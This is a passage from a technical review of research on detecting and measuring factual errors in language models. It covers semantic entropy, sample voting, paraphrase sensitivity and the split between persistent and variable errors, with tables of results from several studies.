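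Their experiments still counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including the kinds they exclude, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds arbitrary errors. They also reasoned that the trained classifier could in principle learn to spot consistent errors too, so its lower score suggested that arbitrary errors were a main category. That inference depends on the classifier being good.

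### How the measurement goes wrong

A detector can misjudge which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their program's judgements by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Wrongly separating one of ten equivalent answers raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. Their program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Whether the two answers are equivalent depends on what the person asking wants to know.

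The opposite mistake, merging answers that differ, hides an error. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues needed a method that worked in five languages, so in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) they grouped answers by the similarity of numerical representations of their meaning. With a similarity threshold, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", which differ by one character, could easily end up in the same group.

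Taking too few samples can make the entropy estimate too low. If a model's true probabilities for three answers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, five samples will all agree about 17% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0 instead of 0.80. With ten samples, this happens about 3% of the time. A model that picks birthdays evenly from the whole year has a true entropy of 5.9, but the discrete version can't exceed 1.6 with five samples. It can take only seven different values, so many questions get the same score.

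Drawing the usual ten samples takes too much computation for many practical uses, according to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025). The paper's method starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy and updates it after each sample. It also uses the probability of each sampled text as a minimum for the probability of its meaning. If the model wrote "It's Paris" with a probability of 0.95, a single sample is enough to show that the entropy must be low. The method stops sampling once its estimate is certain enough, so difficult questions get more samples. It matched the AUROC of the earlier method with 59% of the samples. It does not help detect consistent errors, because their true entropy is low.

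**Long answers.** Two accurate biographies of the same person may share few facts, for example if one describes the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into separate claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sample three new answers to each question, compute the entropy of those answers and the original claim together, and average the results over the claim's questions. On 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 lesser-known people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true. The test was small, and the procedure needs many more model calls because it generates several questions for each claim and samples several answers to each question.

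*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version for single claims. It takes 25 samples, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or do not address the claim, and computes the entropy across the three groups. The entropy measures how much the samples disagree about the claim rather than how much they support it. If all 25 samples contradicted a claim, the entropy would be 0 and the detector would not flag the claim, whereas the SelfCheckGPT score would be at its maximum.

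**Several right answers.** Like the simple disagreement rate, entropy can be high because a question has several right answers, not because the model is ignorant. A model asked for a country that borders Spain, which answers France half the time and Portugal the other half, has an entropy of 0.69. A model that gives the same wrong date nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.33. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much one knows. Farquhar and colleagues and Ciosek and colleagues say that they do not separate the two. The detectors therefore work best on questions with one short, definite answer, and most of the tests use questions of this kind.

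### Detectors on newer models

Benchmarks from 2026 give these detectors lower scores than the original papers did. The broadest comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The researchers drew five samples per question at temperature 1 and gave the same samples to every detector that needed them. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as correct or hallucinated, and the researchers excluded noncommittal answers.

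The table gives AUROC averaged over their question-answering datasets. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is how confident the model reports being in that answer, and neither measure needs extra samples.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
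| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |

Perplexity detected errors on these questions better than both sampling methods did, for all four models. It is calculated from the probabilities of the first answer, so it took a fraction of the computation needed to draw extra answers and check them for disagreement.

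The results varied by task. On maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.509, barely better than chance, while the inference version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.810 from the same samples. The samples evidently contained detectable disagreement, and the two methods differed in how they compared the texts. At least one of the benchmark's three text-comparison methods beat perplexity on maths for each of the four models, but which one did so varied by model, so a user would not know in advance which to choose.

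It is unclear why semantic entropy did so much worse than in 2024. Li and colleagues used half as many samples, other models, a different grader and some datasets with supporting passages, and any of these could matter. But their results undermine the inference that most errors are arbitrary, which was drawn from semantic entropy's earlier win over a trained classifier. This time SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states (the numbers a model computes internally), beat semantic entropy by 10–22 points on question answering, though it had labelled examples from the same datasets to learn from. "Evidence from inside the model" discusses what such classifiers detect.

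*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 150 questions. Agreement between five samples scored 0.638, and the models' ratings of their own answers scored 0.688. Semantic entropy, however, tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of what the test assumes. Cherif attributes this to the small models converging on common misconceptions when they were wrong and phrasing correct answers in many different ways. If so, the grouping step also failed, because it should have counted different phrasings of one answer as the same.

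The reversal did not occur in every case. Cherif corrected for it by flipping the semantic entropy values for every model, and the measure then scored only 0.307 for Qwen2.5-3B on the TruthfulQA questions. It would have scored 0.693 without the flip, so the usual link between disagreement and error held for that model. TruthfulQA questions are designed to elicit misconceptions, and 93% of the answers to them were wrong. With only 50 questions per dataset, the figures for individual models are rough.

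Sampling methods also did worse than other detectors in two more comparisons. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT, against 0.825 for its own detector, which combines 31 features. The researchers ran these baselines to compare with their own method, so they had little incentive to tune them. Datta and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and found that detectors that use the model's internal activity outperformed both sampling methods. When the models moved from English to languages with less training data, their accuracy often fell several times more than the detectors' did, so detection can still work in a language where the model knows less.

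OpenHalDet, HalluScan and Datta and colleagues' study all tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the GPT-6, Claude and Gemini models that most people now use. The scores may not carry over to these stronger models, because they get more of the easy facts right and their remaining errors could be more or less consistent than those of a small model. Discrete semantic entropy needs only text, so researchers could run the same comparison on the leading commercial models.

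### Voting among samples

Comparing samples can improve answers as well as flag suspect ones. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different routes.

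On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting among sampled answers raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. On at least 17.9% of the problems, the greedy answer was wrong but the most common sampled answer was right. Those errors were variable, since the model could solve the same problems in other samples. The share of samples that agreed with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy.

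Wang and colleagues found that the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities once they adjusted for length, so agreement between solutions carried information that the probability of any one solution did not. This fits the maths results in OpenHalDet better than the question-answering ones. Independent routes to a maths solution can confirm each other, but there is no second route to recalling a name or a date.

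Voting works when the right answer is more common among the samples than any single wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the right answer can win the vote even if a model gives it only 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each gets 10%, and with enough samples the right answer comes out ahead. But if one wrong answer gets 40%, adding samples lowers the chance of a correct result from 30% with a single sample to almost zero with a large vote.

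Voting also cannot give a model an ability it lacks. Wang and colleagues asked UL2-20B, a smaller Google model, to join the last letters of four words, and it scored 0% with or without voting. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after four possible flips, voting raised its score only from 50.4% to 50.5%.

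## Asking the same question in different words

If a model gives different answers to two wordings of a question under greedy decoding, the change in wording is the most likely cause, since numerical noise has a smaller effect. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (October 2026), Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question changed whether the answer was right in up to 16.4% of cases, while rerunning the same wording did so in at most 4.9%.

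Rewording a question also changes whether the answer is correct more often than resampling with the same wording does. On TruthfulQA, two sampled answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 17.2% of the time when the wording changed, compared with 6.6% when it stayed the same. The pattern held in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where it got only about 1% right, so two answers could rarely differ in correctness.

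Rewording a question tests understanding more directly than asking it again in the same words. A system with a good internal model of a task should give the same answer however the question is phrased, but it can understand the task even if two randomly sampled answers to the same wording differ.

### Early results

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave BERT and other models of the time sentences with a missing word, such as "Homeland premiered on …" and "Homeland originally aired on …". They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings of the same fact 61% of the time. It was right on 48% of facts with the standard wording, on 66% with at least one wording and on 30% with every wording. It had to choose from a list of possible answers, so free answers would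 probably have varied more.

Only some of BERT-large's errors changed with the wording. It gave Adriaan Pauw's birthplace as Amsterdam (correct), Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the phrasing. It wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo Messenger for all three phrasings that the paper lists. A rule that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was perfectly consistent but only 23% accurate.

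Even the layout of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the capital letters, punctuation, spacing and numbering style in prompts for 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and LLaMA-2-13B had a gap of 76 points on one task. The effect persisted in larger models and when prompts included more worked examples.

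### Thirteen models and four tests

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, using whole questions and free-form answers. The factual questions came from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and the maths problems came from GSM8K and MATH-500.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each time, it was given either a tip, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, or a tone, such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase was still the same request as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two versions implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92–98% of them, depending on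 the test.

Average accuracy across the wordings usually differed from accuracy on the original wording by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions were much less stable. The researchers labelled each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On up to 23% of questions, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across the paraphrases. On up to 47.6% of questions, answers to the different wordings received at least two different labels.

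As with repeated runs, gains and losses cancelled out in the averages. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and when the researchers took the most common label for each question, yet 23% of its labels were different.

More capable models tended to be more stable. GPT-4.1 had conflicting labels on 30% of SimpleQA questions, 21% of TruthfulQA questions, 15% of GSM8K problems and 8% of MATH-500 problems.

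### Right once, on average or every time

Faghih and colleagues separate three kinds of accuracy. A question can count as correct if the model gets at least one wording right, or only if it gets every wording right. Average accuracy is the share of wordings it gets right. Here is an invented example with four questions and four wordings of each:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right | At least one | All |
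|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 100% | yes | yes |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | 75% | yes | no |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 25% | yes | no |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0% | no | no |
| **Total** | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | **50%** | **75%** | **25%** |

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA had a similar spread. It answered 49.2% of questions correctly in at least one wording and 25.0% correctly in every wording, with an average accuracy of 37.4% across wordings.

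The October study used six tests, including MMLU, which tests academic knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The table gives the median across 18–21 models.

| Test | All wordings | Original wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
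| MATH-500 | 68.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| MMLU | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| BFCL | 58.2% | 74.2% | 84.1% |

Two models with the same average can be very different. If *A* is the share of a question's wordings that a model gets right, then over *k* randomly chosen wordings

$$P(\text{at least one right})=1-(1-A)^k \qquad P(\text{all right})=A^k$$

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average score on MMLU. When each question was asked in five wordings, Llama-3-8B scored 10.0 points higher on getting all five right but 9.3 points lower on getting at least one right. Its correct answers came from fewer questions, but it gave them more consistently across wordings.

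### Could one right answer be a lucky guess?

Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to even one wording of a question as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it. They argue that free-form answers are very hard to guess. For example, a city named at random would almost never be the capital of France.

But a model that hasn't learned the answer to a question is still more likely to give a plausible answer than an implausible one. If it has learned roughly when a band was active, a question about the year of the band's first album may have only ten or twenty plausible answers.

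Suppose a guess is right 5% of the time and guesses for different wordings are independent. The chance of at least one correct guess over *n* wordings is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 wordings and 79% for 30. A model that knew none of the answers could therefore appear to know most of them if the researchers tried enough wordings. In practice, a model may repeat a guess for several wordings, which makes a lucky success less likely. If it always repeated its guess, the chance would stay at 5%.

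MMLU shows how serious this problem can be. Its questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. The October study had a median of seven wordings per MMLU question. Seven independent random guesses would include at least one right answer 87% of the time (1 − 0.75⁷), and the median model also got at least one wording right on 87% of questions. But it got every wording right on 46% of questions, which shows some knowledge, because random guessing would get all seven right less than once in 10,000 questions.

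A lucky guess is less likely when a question has many possible answers. If each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, ten independent guesses will include a correct one only about 1% of the time. The chance of a lucky guess depends on the number of answers to which the model assigns substantial probability, which may be far smaller than the number a person could list.

Repeated success is stronger evidence than a single hit. With a 5% guess rate, ten independent wordings produce two or more hits 9% of the time and three or more only 1% of the time. The October study includes a measure of this, the chance that a success on one wording repeats on another:

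$$P(\text{second right}\mid\text{first right})=\frac{E[A^2]}{E[A]}$$

where *E* is the average over questions. If a model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, this is 100%. If it guesses with the same chance of success on every question, it equals the model's average accuracy. In the invented example it is 81%, or 75% if the second wording has to be a different one.

GPT-4.1's three scores on SimpleQA imply that when it answered a question correctly, it would also answer a different wording correctly at least about 80% of the time. Uniform guessing would give 37%. Most of its right answers were therefore not lucky guesses, but the scores don't show whether it was guessing on the questions it got right on only one or two wordings.

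A model can also repeatedly answer correctly because some questions are easy to guess, so researchers have to estimate the guess rate for each kind of question. One simple way is Elazar and colleagues' rule of always giving the most common answer. That rule was right 23% of the time, so a single correct answer on one of their facts is weak evidence of knowledge. Calderon and colleagues require a model to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time, which is much harder to do by luck.

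"Wrong answers that stay the same, right answers that change" describes a test that involves asking again after a correct answer. "Evidence from inside the model" covers attempts to measure what a model knows from its internal activity.

### Paraphrases that change the question

Even a low rate of faulty paraphrases can affect many questions, because each question has several paraphrases. On GSM8K, human reviewers disagreed with the July study's automatic checks on 7.6% of pairs. If all of those pairs contained faulty paraphrases, spread evenly over questions with about eight paraphrases each, nearly half of the questions would have at least one.

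Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge, and human agreement rose to 97.7%. The share of problems on which GPT-3.5's original answer differed in correctness from its majority result stayed at about 13%, but the share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers conclude that stricter checks leave the overall pattern unchanged. That is fair for the weaker models, but faulty paraphrases seem to have caused a third to a half of the mismatches for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

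A paraphrase can also reveal part of the answer. "What does Sotorasib target?" and "Which KRAS mutation does Sotorasib target?" have the same answer, but the second question contains most of it. If a model answers only the second correctly, that does not show accessible knowledge, meaning information the model can state in response to at least one prompt without a hint. The check that each version implies the other should remove many such cases.

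### Grading errors

A grading program may accept an answer in one format and reject the same answer in another. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity earlier studies reported. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates on six tests. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored Gemma-2 by which option it gave the highest probability, the kind of scoring Sclar and colleagues mainly used. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

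Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt templates have very little effect on correctness, but their human grading is less reassuring. Annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates and found that correctness stayed the same for 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA. Better grading removed the huge swings in total accuracy, but correctness still depended on the template for about a quarter of the questions.

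The 88% on SimpleQA doesn't necessarily show reliable knowledge. That test used GPT-4.1-mini, which got only 16% of SimpleQA questions right in the July study, and a question it gets wrong under every template counts as agreement.

### Changes in willingness to answer

When researchers treat "not attempted" as a separate label, a model that answers one wording and declines another counts as inconsistent even if it never contradicts itself. This explains one of the highest figures in the July study, where Qwen3-1.7B had conflicting labels on 47% of SimpleQA questions but was right on at least one wording for only 2.4%. Almost all of the conflicts were therefore between a wrong answer and no answer. They are evidence that wording affected whether the model guessed, but almost no evidence about facts it had stored and failed to retrieve.

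The same problem affects a method Faghih and colleagues tried for recovering stored knowledge. They told models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, but some of them also guessed much more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. The method worked better on GPT-4.1, whose right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its wrong answers barely changed.

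### Adding a neutral sentence

Another way to vary a prompt is to add an irrelevant sentence before the unchanged question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) used sentences that were on the same topic but didn't help with the answer. For example, they placed "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to prompts with added sentences, then measured the distance between the two distributions of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score, cross-contextual consistency, is one minus that distance.

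They tested how well this score predicted a right answer, compared with agreement between reruns and agreement between paraphrases, and averaged the results over 16 models. The new score had the highest AUROC on all six tests, with reruns second and paraphrases third. On SimpleQA the figures were 0.823, 0.792 and 0.773, and on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, they were 0.917, 0.861 and 0.841.

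Agreement between answers to paraphrased prompts predicted correctness slightly less well than agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, even though rewording makes answers vary more. Wu and colleagues note that paraphrasing can change a prompt's meaning, which would add variation unrelated to whether the model knows the answer.

Their score could in principle fail to detect guessing, because it measures whether the distribution of answers changes, not how spread out the answers are. A model that guessed birthdays evenly across the year would have the same distribution with and without the added sentence, so its true score would be perfect. With only 30 answers in each group, though, the two samples would rarely match, and the measured score would probably be lower.

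### Searching for wordings that cause errors

Ordinary paraphrases may miss the wordings most likely to cause wrong answers. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find these wordings. During training, a paraphrase earned a reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged that it kept the original meaning, and a larger reward if it also differed from other paraphrases and led a question-answering model to a wrong answer. The researchers then tested other models on questions that those models had answered correctly in the original wording.

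GPT-5 was the most stable model. A single paraphrase led it to a wrong answer on 6–10% of these questions, depending on the test, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 15–26%. For DeepSeek-V3, the ranges were 40–46% and 51–61%.

Some of these failures would have occurred even without the special training. When the small model wrote paraphrases without it, one paraphrase per question led Llama-3.1-8B to a wrong answer on 34% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally got right, compared with 55% after training. Some of those original right answers were lucky guesses, and the model may easily get those questions wrong when they are reworded.

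The training method makes faulty paraphrases a particular concern. A paraphrase that changes the meaning but passes DeepSeek-V3's check earns the same reward as one that exposes a real weakness. The researchers used the same kind of check in the evaluation, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may affect their results.

The newest models that Yu and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues tested are GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the rates they found may not apply to the latest frontier models. A newer model can also be more dependable without being more capable. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-mini had nearly the same average score as the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but over five wordings of each question it was 9.6 points better at getting all five right and 6.8 points worse at getting at least one right.

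Larger models generally gave more consistent answers, but the effect of step-by-step reasoning depended on the test. In the October study, Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models. On GSM8K, the share of problems the models got right in every wording rose from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, that share fell from 51.6% to 40.6%, although the share they got right in at least one wording rose from 86.3% to 89.5%.

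### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can train a model directly to give the same answer to different wordings. Elazar and colleagues did so with BERT-base by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\sum_{n<m}\big[D(Q_n\|Q_m)+D(Q_m\|Q_n)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$$

$Q_n$ is the model's probability distribution over possible answers for wording *n*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The first term penalises differences between the answer distributions for different wordings, and λ sets its weight. The second term is BERT's usual training objective of filling in missing words.

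They trained on three kinds of fact and tested on 25 others. Agreement between wordings rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts the model got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Training without the consistency term raised agreement to 60.9%, so nearly half of the gain in agreement came from the extra practice at filling in words.

Removing the second term had a much larger effect. Agreement rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%, which is lower than a model would score by always giving the most common answer. A model can satisfy the first term by giving the same answer to everything, whether or not the answer is right.

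Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions reworded by their paraphrasing model, then tested it on eight paraphrases of each question from several other models. With paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, the results on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, were:

| Accuracy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| On every wording | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| On average | 21.6% | 26.3% |
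| On at least one wording | 42.0% | 36.0% |

Before training, the model answered every wording correctly for 14% of the questions it got right at least once. After training, it did so for 51%. The same pattern appeared on PopQA, a test whose questions were not used in training. There, the share of questions the model got right in every wording rose from 6.1% to 10.6%, while the share it got right in at least one wording fell from 26.5% to 24.5%.

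The fall in accuracy on at least one wording has two possible explanations. Training may have made the model give the same guess for every wording of a question, leaving fewer chances to be right by luck. Or it may have made some facts harder to retrieve by fixing the model on a wrong answer that it had previously given only for some wordings. To help distinguish these, one could check how many of the eight wordings had produced each lost correct answer before training. A correct answer to only one wording could easily have been luck, while correct answers to five or six would suggest that the model could no longer retrieve a fact it had learned.

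## Wrong answers that stay the same, right answers that change

An answer can be right or wrong, and it can stay the same or change when someone asks the question again. The table gives invented numbers for 100 questions, each asked once and then several more times in different wordings.

| First answer | Later answers agree | Later answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong | 20 (persistent errors) | 20 (variable errors) |

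A user who rejects every answer that changes will reject 30 of the 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 10 are right. Of the 70 answers the user accepts, another 20 are wrong. The check catches only half of the errors because a persistent error looks the same to the user as a consistently correct answer. Inconsistency can therefore identify only some hallucinations, and the share depends on how many errors are persistent, which differs greatly between models and subjects.

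### Same score, different errors

Ganesh and colleagues measured this split for 16 open models, from GPT-J to Llama 3, on eight multiple-choice tests. The models are old and small by current standards, with at most 30 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model many versions of every question, including the questions it had answered correctly the first time.

To make the versions for Med-HALT, a test of medical knowledge, they shuffled the answer options into 20 orders. For TruthfulQA, they shuffled the six sample questions and answers that come before the real question into 50 orders. For Wiki-FACTOR, where the model has to pick the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used ten automatic paraphrases without checking that the meaning stayed the same.

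They measure ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different choices, and self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same choice on a single question. Self-consistency is one minus the rate of disagreement from "Running the same prompt again".

Ganesh and colleagues count a question as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. If a model gives one answer in 18 of 20 orders and a different one in the other two, self-consistency is 0.82, so the question counts as stable, though it still adds to the ambiguity. A split of 17 to 3 gives 0.745, so the question counts as unstable.

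On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat had an average accuracy of 34.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across 20 orders of the answer options. Yet its ambiguity, the share of questions whose answers depended on that order, was 60.5%. Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for this pattern of nearly stable total scores and changing individual answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but an ambiguity of 31.0%.

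These figures put a minimum on the number of persistent errors. If a model never changes its answer to a question, it is either always right or always wrong. The share of questions it always gets right cannot be higher than its average accuracy, so

$$\text{always wrong}\;\geq\;100\%-\text{ambiguity}-\text{accuracy}$$

| Model and test | Accuracy | Ambiguity | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
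| Llama3-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | at least 43.5% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% | at least 45.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | at least 34.4% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat, Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | at least 4.6% |

On TruthfulQA, at least two-thirds of both models' errors were persistent, which makes sense for a test of common misconceptions. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks when asked who first refused to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, Llama's variable errors were mostly about numbers. It switched between 1, 2, 3 and 4 when asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth.

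Some of the contrast between the two tests may come from how the researchers varied the prompts. Shuffling the options can expose a tendency to favour one position, such as the first, while shuffling the sample questions keeps the options in the same order.

A model's answers can also be very stable when its accuracy is no better than chance. On FEVER, a true-or-false test, Bloom-7.1B scored 50.0% but changed its answer on only 0.6% of claims, probably because it gave nearly all of them the same label. GPT-J scored 51% on another true-or-false test, but it gave both answers to every statement as the sample questions varied.

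Some persistent errors may be caused by the test rather than the model. One Med-HALT question requires a diagnosis from a photograph of a rash that the test doesn't include. TruthfulQA marks a model wrong for listing Enrico Fermi among physics Nobel laureates "from America". Fermi was born in Italy and later became a US citizen, so the answer depends on what "from" means. A model that gives a defensible answer every time will look persistently wrong if the answer key has a different one.

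The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT was typically 25–30%, but they were consistently right on only 15–20% of questions, so some of their right answers changed with the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues argue that such answers deserve as much caution as wrong ones. This is sensible advice for users, who can't tell which of the changing answers is right, but it is too strict as a measure of what a model has stored. A model that gets an obscure fact right for most wordings of the question has probably learned it.

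### Do detectors find errors or instability?

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". They tested four detectors (perplexity, entropy, surprisal and SelfCheck), none of which compares repeated samples. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. Surprisal compares the model's internal representation of the question with and without the answer. SelfCheck takes its name from SelfCheckGPT but only measures the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the chosen answer is correct.

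For each of the 16 models, the researchers averaged a detector's scores over the right answers and over the wrong ones. They used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the two averages differed systematically across the models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. The table gives the p-values for right against wrong answers first, then for stable against unstable ones. A low p-value means a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

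| Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.899 / <0.001 | 0.063 / <0.001 | 0.782 / 0.025 | 0.065 / <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 0.039 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 | 0.231 / 0.003 | 0.001 / 0.058 |
| Med-HALT | <0.001 / <0.001 | 0.404 / <0.001 | 0.003 / 0.008 | 0.003 / <0.001 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the detectors separated stable from unstable answers in 11 of 12 cases and right from wrong answers in six. They track stability more closely, but "not correctness" is too strong. On Wiki-FACTOR, SelfCheck separated right from wrong answers better than stable from unstable ones.

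That exception depends on the cut-off for counting a question as stable. When the researchers lowered it from 0.8 to 0.7, SelfCheck's p-values on Wiki-FACTOR became 0.176 for correctness and below 0.001 for stability. The change in the correctness p-value is puzzling, because the cut-off should not affect which answers are right.

P-values also don't measure how well a detector works. A tiny difference that appears in all 16 models gives a very low p-value, and so does a difference in the wrong direction, where right answers look more suspicious than wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide some of the detectors' predictive power.

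Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested several error detectors, including semantic entropy, which compares sampled answers. For each factual question, they took a model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted the error as consistent. They then tested each detector on two sets with the same number of errors, all consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other.

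Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on the inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on the consistent ones. The low scores on consistent errors were almost inevitable, because semantic entropy measures only variation and the researchers selected these errors for having none. Some right answers do vary, so they can have higher entropy than the consistent errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

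Detectors that don't rely on sampling also did worse on consistent errors, though the test's design did not guarantee this result. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.75–0.86 on consistent errors and 0.86–0.96 on inconsistent ones. Consistent errors are therefore harder to detect in general, but still detectable.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that continues, checking whether a model's answers disagree will catch a smaller share of its factual errors as models grow.

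The share of errors that are consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1. Then 15 samples would all be wrong 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 0.99, and all 15 would be wrong 83% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as consistent would probably vary at a higher temperature.

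### Trying to get the right answer out

Kim and colleagues sort errors with a re-elicitation test, which checks whether any equivalent prompt leads the model to the right answer. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. After a wrong answer, they asked the question again in up to 450 ways, combining up to 30 paraphrases, three instructions to answer briefly, and five decoding settings.

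Here, an error counts as variable if at least one of these answers is right, and as persistent if all of them are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ from each other.

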